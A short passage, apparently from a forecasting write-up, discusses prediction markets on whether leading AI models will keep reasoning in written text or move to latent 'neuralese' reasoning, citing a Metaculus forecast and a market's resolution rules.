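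The market on alien reasoning also becomes void if no leading model still reasons in text, so its odds leave out the possibility that latent reasoning replaces written reasoning entirely. In Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), a larger group of 49 forecasters estimated that the first model with this form of latent reasoning would be publicly released on 1 December 2027. A model that loops through its layers a fixed number of times, as Astra may do, would not count as neuralese in Schulz's market, because the number of passes it makes without writing text is limited.
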